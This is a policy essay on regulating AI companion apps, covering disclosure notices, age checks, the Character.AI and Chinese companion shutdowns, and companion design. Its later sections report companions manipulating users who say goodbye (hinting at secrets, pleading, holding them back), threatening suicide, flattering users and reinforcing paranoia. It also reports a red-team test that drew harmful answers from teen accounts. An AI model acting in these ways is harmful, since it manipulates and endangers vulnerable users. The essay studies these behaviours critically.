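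The effects of messages shown to gamblers did not differ significantly between real play and the laboratory, but even a large effect can leave most people playing. On one gambling site, 45 of 4,205 sessions ended when a message appeared after 1,000 slot games, compared with 5 of 4,220 at the same point before the site introduced the message. The message made sessions about nine times as likely to end at that point, but 99% still continued. On a site that already used a simple pop-up, a fuller message raised the share who stopped from 0.7% to 1.4%.

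Messages about the player's own behaviour, such as reaching a limit she had set, were the most effective, while general facts about the odds did little. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* cites experiments in which questions such as "Do you know how long you have been playing?" worked better than plain information. This suggests that a companion app would do better to tell a user that it is 1 a.m. and she has been talking since ten than to repeat that she is talking to software.

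The comparison with gambling messages has limits. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, only two followed people up, for two weeks at most, and few included problem gamblers. Nobody had properly tested whether people learn to ignore the messages, though this seems likely with fixed reminders. In *Designing for the Moment* (2026), a study of prompts to do one-minute activities, preset two-hour reminders helped some participants but were so easy to ignore that most never went back to them. Gambling messages can correct a false belief about winning or point out losses the player hasn't kept track of, but an attached companion user may have no false belief to correct, and reminding her that she is lonely might make her want to keep talking.

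### What disclosure is good for

Adding a notice takes a company little work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that checked whether its chatbot met the European Union's disclosure rule. The audit and paperwork took about two hours, though the chatbot already had suitable notices and wasn't a companion. If a notice takes so little work, it could be worthwhile even if it helped only one user in a thousand, provided it didn't upset many of the others.

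Some people do need to be told that they are talking to a machine. *Technological folie à deux* warns that chatbots may pose a greater risk to people whose mental health conditions affect how they test beliefs against reality. People with mental illness may also fail to realise that a chatbot can't look after them in a crisis, according to *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*. Most children don't know that an AI can't tell true statements from false ones, so a warning about that would probably be more useful to them than "I am an AI".

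Disclosure rules also make deception easier to prosecute. A regulator can show that a required notice was missing, or that a bot claimed to be a human psychologist, without proving that the bot made anyone dependent. Utah already requires mental health chatbots to answer truthfully when users ask whether they are AI, and there seems to be no good objection to extending that rule to companions.

Companies may use the notice as a legal defence. American cigarette makers argued in court that smokers had read the warnings on the packet and so had accepted the risk. A companion company could make the same argument about the reminder it shows every three hours, so legislators should make clear that a notice doesn't excuse a manipulative product.

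### A timer or a trigger

A notice shown every three hours is easy to audit and doesn't require the company to analyse what users write. But it appears regardless of whether the user is confused, grieving or joking. The alternative is a notice triggered by signs of confusion, such as a user asking whether the companion is a real person or making plans to meet it.

Frei and Sparzynski suggest another trigger, limiting repeated reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about reminders in those same conversations. Both could be right about the effect, since a reminder may weaken attachment most when it hurts the user most. *The illusion of empathy* found that people judged AI-generated messages about a terminal illness more harshly than ones about a birth. So confusion seems a better trigger than intimacy, because a confused user can learn something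 from the reminder.

Detecting confusion would be difficult, though. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are confused, and the software catches 80 of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 575 people, including 495 who weren't confused. Many of those 495 would be role-playing, and "are you really alive?" may be a line in their story. A gentle notice would do these users little harm, but some would resent having their conversations monitored.

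A trial could compare the two by randomly assigning adult companion users to a fixed notice, a triggered notice or neither. A fourth group would get break prompts that don't mention AI, to separate the effect of the interruption from that of the information. Everyone would also get a notice at the start. The trial would run for several months, with crisis protocols active throughout. Researchers would measure what users believe about the companion, how much they confide in it, how dependent they are on it and how long they talk to it. They would also measure distress soon after each notice, especially among users with few friends.

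Because few users are confused, comparing whole groups would hide most of the effect of a triggered notice. The detection software should therefore run in every group, even where it triggers no notice, so that researchers can compare flagged users who saw a notice with flagged users who didn't. With the invented error rates above, researchers would need about 3,000 users in each group to detect a moderate effect among flagged users.

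If the triggered notice corrected more false beliefs and caused no more distress, it should replace the timer. If the two did equally well, the timer would be better because it requires no monitoring. The trial would have to take place somewhere that doesn't already require the timer, which rules out New York.

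## Whether age limits keep minors away, and what they cost

A company can show the same notice to every user, but it can't enforce an age limit without working out which users are children. Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. All these methods let some minors in and wrongly flag some adults as minors.

### How companies work out a user's age

The oldest method is to ask. This mostly stops children who are honest or who don't much care about getting in.

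California's planned age signal would have the phone or computer send apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Eichen and Leong explain that the law treats a developer who receives the signal as knowing the user's age range. The signal takes no effort from the user and reveals little else about them, but it is only as accurate as the age somebody typed in when setting up the device. That age is probably more reliable than one entered on a website, because a parent often sets up a child's phone and has less reason to lie.

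Software can estimate a person's age from a selfie without needing their name. The Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial tested commercial systems in 2025. In early results, 85% of estimates were within 18 months of the person's true age. The final report found the systems about 92% accurate for adults, but much less reliable for people within two or three years of 16. They can't easily distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, for example. Companies can compensate by asking everyone who looks under 21 for a document proving their age, which catches more minors but inconveniences more young adults.

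Identity documents are the most accurate method if the company also checks that the face matches, but some people don't have any.

Behavioural prediction infers age from how someone uses the product. Character.AI at first judged users partly by the kind of characters they chose, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. OpenAI's system uses signals such as account age and the times of day the account is active. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that this system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With this method, most users don't have to prove their age, but companies must analyse everyone's behaviour and may mistake an adult who likes cartoon characters for a teenager.

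### What small error rates do to large numbers

Suppose a companion app has 10 million users, 10% of them minors, and its age check catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The check would miss 100,000 minors and wrongly flag 450,000 adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Passed as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million minors | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| 9 million adults | 450,000 | 8,550,000 |

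The check stops 900,000 minors and misses 100,000. It also flags 450,000 adults, so a third of the people it flags are adults.

That third depends heavily on the share of users who are minors. If only 1% were, the same check would catch 90,000 minors and flag 495,000 adults, so about 85% of those flagged would be adults. Age checks therefore inconvenience more adults for each minor they stop when an app has few young users.

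Allowing repeated attempts also weakens an age check. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report by Australia's online safety regulator, found that some social media platforms had let children repeat the same check until they passed. If each attempt gave a child an independent 10% chance of passing, 41% of children would pass within five attempts. The true figure would be lower, because a child looks about the same age on every attempt. Still, a company that allows unlimited attempts can't rely on the accuracy its supplier measured for a single attempt.

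### Character.AI's exclusion of teenagers

The closest thing to a test of an age limit on AI companions is Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. The company also introduced an age-assurance system to sort users into age brackets (Nolan, 2025). Minors could still make images and read their old chats, and the company was developing videos, stories and streams for them.

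The exclusion probably affected many teenagers. Character.AI had about 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, and more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18, according to a court notice described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). That share is close to the 10% in the example, and it leaves out children who gave an adult's age. In a Pew survey covered by Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 9% of American teenagers said they had used the app.

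Nobody seems to have published how many minors stopped using Character.AI. Simply comparing use before and after November would be misleading, because under-18 use had already fallen noticeably after earlier safety measures, according to Dataconomy's *Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025).

Some minors still got past the age limit. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, calls the company's age enforcement weak and mentions anecdotal evidence of continued access, but does not estimate how common this is. In the October 2026 court notice, a coalition of state attorneys general objected that the exclusion applied only to users the company correctly identified as minors and didn't cover a feature called Stories. The exclusion was also voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it.

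The company filed for bankruptcy that month and may soon have a new owner. Excluding teenagers does not seem to have ruined it, though other developers might conclude that it did. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to court papers cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators.

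Some of the excluded teenagers looked for another companion. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives, and smaller developers trying to recruit them. An expert told the Bureau that such platforms were "slipping through the cracks" of Britain's online safety law. The threads show that some teenagers still wanted a companion after the exclusion, but we can't use them to estimate what share moved to another one, because those who lost interest had no reason to post.

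Teenagers who reacted publicly were often distressed. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes Olga Lopez, 13, as saying, "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots." Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. In posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, some people accepted targeted limits but argued that total exclusion would remove support along with the harm. Such reactions could be a reason to exclude teenagers before they become attached, or not to exclude them at all.

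### Australia's limit on social media

Australia has much better measurements, though for social media. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been spare or forgotten.

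The regulator eSafety surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the law took effect and about three months after (*Early days, early insights*, 2026).

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
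| Parent unaware of the child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About seven in ten of the children who had accounts before the age limit still had one afterwards. Weak enforcement explained this more than evasion did. Half of those with accounts said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said a check had got their age wrong. Many accounts listed an age of 16 or over, but other ways around the rules were less common. So the survey mostly measured the effect of a limit that companies barely enforced. If they enforce it properly, more children may look for ways around it.

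A smaller study of 408 adolescents, led by the University of Newcastle in Australia, included some who were too old for the law to cover. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms. Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, but rose among those over 16. If daily use would otherwise have risen as much among the younger teenagers, the law had a somewhat larger effect than the change in their own use suggests.

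The change in what children believed about their peers may matter more than the early fall in accounts, because norms depend on such beliefs. The share of parents who felt pressured to allow what other parents allow also fell, from 22.6% to 17.3%. The law may have made it easier for parents to say no, even though companies barely enforced it.

The drop in parents' awareness is more worrying. Some children may have started hiding their use, or parents may have assumed that the law had ended it. The same could happen with AI companions, which are easier to hide.

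Children didn't use AI chatbots significantly more or less often, so there is no sign that they replaced social media with companions. But most of them still used social media, so few needed a replacement.

### Gaming limits in South Korea and China

From 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Choi and colleagues (2018) examined several years of a national youth survey and found no practically meaningful reduction in internet use among the adolescents subject to the curfew. The curfew largely left out phone games, which grew popular in the meantime, and South Korea abolished it at the start of 2022.

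China went further in 2019, limiting minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed over seven billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to be used for heavy play in a given week after the rules began, an increase that the researchers considered too small to matter in practice.

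However, the study's data didn't include players' ages. Heavy play might have fallen among minors while rising among adults, though nothing in the study suggests this. The data also came from one segment of the games industry, so the study doesn't rule out an effect in games that enforced the limits more strictly.

These gaming rules are closer to the daily time limits in California's Adam's Law than to a ban. They suggest that limiting one kind of product does little when children can switch to a similar product or play on an account that doesn't identify them as minors. Limits on companion apps have the same weakness, since a child whose app stops after two hours can open a general chatbot.

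A teenager who quits Instagram loses touch with friends who stay, while one who quits a companion app loses only the companion. That should make companion apps easier for a casual user to quit. But it also makes switching to another companion app easier, because the teenager doesn't have to persuade friends to move too.

### What age checks cost adults

Age checks create new records that thieves can steal. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about age, so the people at risk included adults trying to correct a mistake, like the 450,000 in the example.

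A companion company already holds its users' secrets, and an identity document attaches a legal name to them. The company can also be sold. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa) reports that in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, the opening bidder offered $10 million for the app and its users' chats, on condition that a court let the chats move without asking users again. Requiring companies to delete age-check data promptly, as New York does, reduces the danger from the documents but not from the conversations.

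University of Maryland researchers estimated in 2024 that about 9% of American citizens of voting age had no current driver's licence and about 1% had no current government photo ID of any kind. If the same 1% applied to the wrongly flagged adults in the example, a company that accepted only government photo ID would shut out 4,500 of them. Most would be young, because facial estimation is least reliable near the cut-off.

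### What exclusion costs young people

Teenagers who have nobody safe to confide in have the most to lose from age limits. In the Trevor Project's 2023 survey of LGBTQ young people in the United States, fewer than 40% described their home as affirming. A gay or transgender 15-year-old might reasonably prefer to try out a new name or come out for the first time to an AI companion, which won't repeat it at school. Nobody seems to have measured what such teenagers lose when an app excludes them, or how often a companion helps them.

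Letting minors in with a parent's permission doesn't help this group much. A boy who asks for permission may have to explain why he wants it, and an alert to his parents could reveal something he wasn't ready to tell them.

Excluding minors can also push teenagers towards less careful services. Suppose 1,000 minors use an app that seriously harms 2% of them, or 20 people. If the app excludes 900 of them, it still harms two of the remaining 100. If 300 of the excluded minors then move to services that seriously harm 6% of their young users, another 18 are harmed, and the total is 20 again. In this example, exclusion reduces harm only if fewer than a third of the excluded minors move to such services.

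These rates are invented, and the real ones could be far more favourable. A law that covers every company should also cause fewer users to switch apps than one company's decision would. But regulators can reach large developers much more easily than one person running an app from another country.

### Whether a leaky limit is still worth having

Defenders of age limits can fairly reply that no limit works perfectly, but an imperfect one can still help. American teenagers find ways to drink, yet Shults and colleagues (2001) found in a review that raising the legal drinking age typically cut crashes in the affected age groups by about 16%. In the companion example, stopping 900,000 minors is still a benefit even if 100,000 get through.

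This reply is strongest for casual users, who may give up at the first obstacle. A dependent teenager has more reason to get past an age check or find another app, so a 90% fall in young users could mean a much smaller fall in harm. The drinking comparison also assumes that the product is harmful. It is well established that alcohol causes crashes, but not that AI companions harm the average teenager who uses them.

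Removing harmful features avoids some of these problems. An app that stops its bots from pleading with anyone to stay protects the 100,000 minors whom the age check missed. If adults may want a feature, such as romance, the company can leave it off until a user proves their age. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor then loses only that feature and can still use the rest of the app.

But the features have to be safe in practice. In October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to parent accounts. Brinsa reports that researchers asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 49 of 120 first answers harmful. They then pressed for up to 20 more minutes in the conversations that had started safely, and the total rose to 98. Two of the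 four parent accounts received a warning.

The researchers pushed much harder than most teenagers would, and OpenAI objected that the group doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products. But gaps in age assurance can't explain the failures, because every account listed its user's age as 13. A company that can't make its bot safe for children it has already identified has a weak case for keeping them as users, at least on subjects like these.

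For most teenagers, access to a general chatbot without romantic or clingy behavior seems a better default than excluding them, partly because they need one for school. Excluding them is easier to defend for apps whose main attraction is a romantic or sexual character, since removing the harmful features would leave little of the product.

New York's newest age rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and most of California's new duties on 1 July, so their results aren't yet known. Australia could measure a change because it surveyed children before its law began. By early December 2026, New York had less than a month left to do the same. A useful survey would cover which chatbots children use, including small apps that a count of closed accounts would miss, and what they use them for.

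## What happens to users when a companion is withdrawn or changed

Companion loss is the removal or marked change of a companion to which a user is attached. Age limits take companions away from minors, and adults can lose theirs when a company retires an old model, goes out of business or drops a feature that a new law has made risky. The loss may feel much the same whatever the cause, but when a law leads to it, it should be counted among that law's harms.

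### What Chinese users lost

On 4 July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba told users of their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, that the features for building and talking to custom characters would close on 15 July, the day China's rules on humanlike AI took effect. Tencent had removed user-built characters from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, and NetEase closed its Miaoshi app on 14 July, according to The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone*.

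People had used the features that the companies withdrew for language learning and writing as well as romantic companionship, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). The companies kept their general assistants and the agents that carry out tasks such as shopping.

Nobody has published how many people lost a companion. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, but most of them may never have had a companion. ByteDance last counted characters in 2024, when there were over 8 million, and some users had made several.

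Users had eleven days' notice, although the government had published the rules three months earlier. Doubao let them read their old conversations until 15 October. But it offered no way to export everything at once, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连*, 2026). One woman with an estimated tens of thousands of messages would have had to select them one by one.

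Qwen users lost access to their conversations at the shutdown. Alibaba's notice explained how to export them before then (王, 2026, *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能*, in the newspaper Beijing Business Today), contrary to The Next Web's claim that Qwen gave users nothing.

ByteDance sent Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. They could move some data there but not the characters' memories of past conversations. One user who tried Maoxiang gave up, partly because the app cut off free conversations after 15 to 20 minutes, and she then had to wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe. Other companion apps reported an influx of users and began checking identity documents, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

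### Whether the rules required the withdrawal

The rules ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, and they encourage companionship services for older people (full text in Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). For adults, the rules prohibit pandering so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. A company could keep offering adult companions if it followed this rule and met the other safety duties.

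Some companies did. MiniMax, which runs the companion app Xingye, told reporters that it planned no major changes, and ByteDance kept Maoxiang open.

But the rules do seem to have caused the closures. A ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer, which Huxiu cites, that the rules were the direct reason and that the risk was too great. Users had made millions of characters, and some had even turned a tool for practising spoken English into a lover. Removing only the romantic characters would have meant checking all of them, so closing the whole feature was less work.

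The fines, at most 200,000 yuan (about $29,000), are too small to explain such caution. Regulators can also order a company to suspend the service, which is a much bigger threat to an app with hundreds of millions of users.

Money probably mattered too. Doubao's notice mentioned only a "product adjustment", but an analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on features with poor commercial prospects. The companies chose to withdraw the characters, but the rules made that the cheapest choice. Legislators elsewhere should expect similar withdrawals when a law gives a large company a vague duty towards a product that earns it little.

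### How users reacted

Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, cried for days. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she says in ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Other users deleted the apps in protest, urged people to phone the authorities, or uploaded their chat histories to other apps to try to bring a partner back.

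Some users had modelled a character on a dead relative, so the shutdown was a second loss for them. But some parents whose small children had used companions heavily were relieved, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

Many Chinese users suspected that the government was restricting companions because it wanted women to have more children. The rules don't mention births, but people may resent a restriction more when they don't believe the stated reason for it.

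### Replika and GPT-4o

Chinese users mourned AI companions before any law was involved. Yang's *‘Cyber heartbreak’ wave sweeps China social media* describes young people writing eulogies for AI partners after system upgrades and server shutdowns. A technology executive told the Economic Observer that some companies had faced crowds of angry users after switching to a better model, because users felt the cleverer character was no longer the same person.

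In the two best-known Western cases, too, the company changed the companion rather than removing it completely. In February 2023, Replika stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many people's ChatGPT companions, with GPT-5. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

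| Case | Main pressure | Notice | What users kept | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Italian privacy order and safety concerns | None | The companion, without erotic role-play | Restored for existing users within weeks |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | New product | None | Chats, with a new model replying | Back for paying users within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Retirement of old models | 15 days | Chats, with a new model replying | Retired from ChatGPT |
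| Doubao, July 2026 | New rules | 11 days | Read-only chats for three months | Users sent to another app |
| Qwen, July 2026 | New rules | 11 days or less | Whatever they exported in time | Feature closed |

Julian De Freitas, Noah Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied the Replika change in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, using user reactions and experiments. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else, though its name and face were the same. The researchers call this identity discontinuity. Users who felt it more strongly tended to mourn the old companion more and value the new one less. In further studies, users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

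This helps explain why a small technical change can feel like losing someone. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a user like the 58-year-old woman with the ChatGPT persona could keep the persona's name and history, but a different model would write its replies, and she might notice the difference within a few sentences.

Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o after OpenAI replaced it in August 2025. Some people relied on the model for work, while others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the lack of choice helped turn private complaints into a protest about users' rights. This suggests companies could avoid some of the anger by letting people decide when to switch, even if they must eventually retire the old model.

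*Large Language Lovers* covers the same event with a larger collection, 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. It tracks the forum's mood and topics day by day before and after GPT-5's release. Participants found the company's changes more disruptive than public opinion.

### What grieving posts can't show

None of these collections of posts can show how common serious distress is. If two million people lose a companion, 1% of them are badly distressed, and half of those write a post, there will be 10,000 distressed posts. There would be just as many if 30% were badly distressed and only one in 60 of those people posted.

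The way researchers collect posts can make this worse. *Large Language Lovers* used both the newest and the highest-scoring posts on the forum, and a moving account of a loss is likely to score well.

OpenAI said in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI had around 800 million weekly users, so that could be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure understates how many would have liked to use the model, because by then most people would have had to pay for it. But it doesn't show how many people used GPT-4o for companionship rather than for other things, such as writing code.

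Surveys often reach only the people most affected. Jaime Banks (2024) found deep grief among 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023, but they had all agreed to answer questions about the loss.

### Why vulnerable users may lose most

Restrictions on AI companions are meant above all to protect lonely, young and mentally fragile people. These users may also depend most on their companions and have the fewest people to turn to when a companion is withdrawn.

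*Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China* (Siu, Osawa and Yang) reports that An Xu, a 15-year-old in Shanghai, had relied on a Doubao companion for emotional support because she was lonely. Ruirui, about to start her last year of school, had spent more than 200 days talking to a character based on a singer she liked. Classmates had insulted her over a problem with her legs, and she gave the character a basic instruction never to look down on her. A regulator might reasonably decide that neither girl should have had such a companion, but removing it would not address An Xu's loneliness or the way Ruirui's classmates treated her.

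A crisis protocol also stops working when the service closes, because there are no more conversations in which the company could detect a crisis. This may be when users are most at risk.

Stigma can make the loss harder to bear. After a death or a divorce, friends usually ask how someone is coping. A person who hid her companion can't explain why she is crying without revealing it, and people may laugh if she does. The bereavement researcher Kenneth Doka uses the term "disenfranchised grief" for grief over losses that other people don't recognise. Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University, says in Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) that users can recover only when others acknowledge their distress. That is probably too strong, since many people get over private losses, but acknowledging someone's distress takes very little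 effort.

### Grief or dependence

Someone who favours restrictions could use this evidence to argue for them. If people cry for days when a company switches off a companion, perhaps they were dependent on it and the company should have acted sooner. People trying to give up alcohol also feel terrible, but that isn't a reason for them to keep drinking.

One user's case supports this reading. A woman surnamed Chen built a Doubao character from her ex-boyfriend's personality and recordings of his voice, and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. The habit became an addiction and made her cling to the past. When the character disappeared, she joined a group defending users' rights and paid to build a copy on another platform. So far she has mostly tried to replace the character, though losing it might eventually help her.

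Users' distress at losing a companion doesn't show whether it was harming them. People grieve for friends and pets that were good for them, but they can also be better off without something they were reluctant to give up. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Their well-being improved slightly, and many used Facebook less afterwards. But those users had volunteered and knew they could return, whereas Doubao's users had no say.

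To tell harm from recovery, researchers would have to follow people for about a year and compare them with similar users who kept their companions.

| First weeks | After a year | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse off | Still worse off | Lasting harm |
| Worse off | About the same | Grief that passed |
| Worse off | Better off | Recovery from dependence |

Studies of how users respond to a companion's withdrawal or change should begin measuring before users hear about it. They should track loneliness, sleep, time with other people, thoughts of suicide, and whether users found a replacement. Without that last measure, someone who switched to another companion app, such as Maoxiang, the same evening would count as having recovered from a loss.

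Doubao users in China, who lost their characters, can be compared with Xingye users, who kept theirs, but only roughly, because people who choose a dedicated companion app may differ from people who make a character inside a general assistant. A company retiring an outdated but reasonably safe model could run a better study by letting a random half of the willing users keep it for another year. Nobody seems to have done this, so we don't yet know which row of the table describes most users.

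### What a careful withdrawal needs

A company can end a user's attachment carefully without knowing whether it was healthy, because gentle treatment makes sense for both grieving and dependent users.

Longer notice is the easiest improvement to make. The Chinese rules require advance notice of a shutdown where possible but set no minimum period, so companies that had three months to prepare could give users eleven days' notice. A law could require, for example, 60 days unless the companion is dangerous. Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* struggled with unpredictable changes to their companions, and the study recommends notice of updates as well as closures. A longer notice period may distress some users, so support needs to be available from the first announcement.

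Users also need an export of their conversations in one readable file. China's rules let users copy their chat records, contrary to The Next Web's claim that they have no right to take their data out. But the duty to allow copying took effect only on the day the features closed, and it doesn't guarantee a convenient export or a way to move a character elsewhere.

A user can load an exported file into an app with weaker safeguards and rebuild a companion that a regulator wanted removed. But withholding the file doesn't prevent this, since a determined user can describe the character from memory, and it deprives users who only want to keep their conversations. A company that closes suddenly may not provide exports, so users should be able to download their records at any time.

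Gradual change means closing the feature to new users first and letting existing users switch when they are ready, up to a deadline. They could try the new version alongside the old one, or use the old one less each week. A company should remove some features immediately, though. If a companion encourages self-harm, for example, the company has to stop that and explain what it has changed.

Users also need a way to reach human support. At minimum, the closure notice should include a helpline number. The company could also staff a support line for some weeks after the closure, since its crisis protocol will no longer identify users at risk, and let users ask in advance for a check-in from a person. The staff should be able to discuss the loss without mocking it or pretending that the companion was alive.

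Under China's rules, providers must already define safety requirements for upgrades and shutdowns. If regulators specified what those requirements should include, companies would find it harder to treat a sudden shutdown as the safest way to comply.

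## How companion models should be designed under norms or under law

Losing an AI companion probably hurts a user more if it has said for months that the two of them need each other. Developers can change what the companion says, though they may first have to undo behavior the model learned in training.

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of single replies or short chats, and people like warmth at first. In a trial that varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was, Kirk and colleagues found that this early liking is misleading. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. They didn't find the warm versions more helpful.

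The trial also compared five strengths of warmth. On a scale where 0 was the unmodified model and 1 the warmest version, attachment peaked at around 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3. The warmest version seems to have put people off. A developer who halves the warmth of an overly warm companion could make users more attached to it, so each change needs testing.

The warm versions differed from the cold ones in several ways, so the trial can't show which feature mattered most. The evidence on single features is patchier.

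### Claimed feelings

When a companion says it is lonely, its user may feel responsible for it, staying up to comfort it or feeling guilty about a weekend away. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the bot if they could no longer talk to it. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a young man told his companion he was tired of studying, and it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

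These are individual cases, but Kirk and colleagues found a broader effect. After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions believed more strongly that AI really is conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect.

A safer companion can be warm without acting needy. If a user shares a good scan result, "That's good news about the scan" is friendly and doesn't suggest that the bot spent the day worrying. If she sincerely asks whether it missed her, it should say that it is an AI and wasn't waiting for her between conversations. If an adult asks for a love story, the character can still say he loves her, as long as the bot doesn't use this to keep her from leaving.

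### Goodbyes

Manipulative responses to goodbyes are the best-documented retention tactic. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded manipulatively to 37% of these farewells on average, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. In these responses, the companion might say the user was leaving too soon, hint at a secret, or describe physically holding the user back.

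The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this, so the behaviour is avoidable. The audit doesn't show that the other companies planned it. Users write the characters on some of the apps, and a model can also learn clingy behaviour from fiction in its training data.

De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and send it a farewell. When the bot just said goodbye, people sent an average of 0.2 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When it said there was one more thing it wanted to tell them, they sent 3.6 more and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing after manipulative replies, but enjoyment didn't. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. People repeated that they wanted to leave in about three-quarters of them, and many were just being polite.

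Market pressure might eliminate pleading farewells but not the most effective tactic, which is hinting at a secret. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. Hinting at a secret kept people longest, yet only 4% of those who wrote back reacted negatively, compared with 33% when the bot "grabbed" their arm.

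When a user says goodbye, it is safer for the companion to say goodbye back without asking a question, making a new offer or acting hurt, unless the user seems to be in danger. Ending the relationship for good should be just as easy. When one participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* tried to leave a possessive companion, it threatened suicide, and she has been afraid to try another companion since. Knox and colleagues point to Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, as a gentler model. Some died of neglect, which upset children, but others grew up, found a partner and moved away. A developer could write a similarly happy ending for a fictional companion.

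### Flattery

People rate agreement highly because it feels good at the time, so models learn to agree. *Technological folie à deux* argues that a suspicious user who gets agreement can become more certain and write messages that draw still stronger agreement. In 300 simulated conversations where one model played both sides, each side's paranoia increased the other's. The researchers had told some of the simulated chatbots to encourage paranoia, so the result shows how such a loop could work but not how often it happens.

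Milder flattery can also shift a user's judgement. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told her companion that she gave up easily. It replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do", and she began asking for its opinion more often.

A better reply acknowledges the feeling without endorsing the conclusion and ties any praise to something specific. For the 15-year-old boy with the essay, "your second paragraph works because it gives a reason" is more useful than "you're a brilliant writer".

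A companion should also show that it has understood someone before it disagrees with them. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on simulated users and found that challenging someone well was among the models' weakest skills. After controlling for other abilities, it also found that simulated users tended to confide less in models that scored higher on this skill.

### Memory

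A companion can seem to care when it mentions a small detail from weeks ago, as one participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said. A companion could exploit that feeling by reminding a user that she once called it her only friend.

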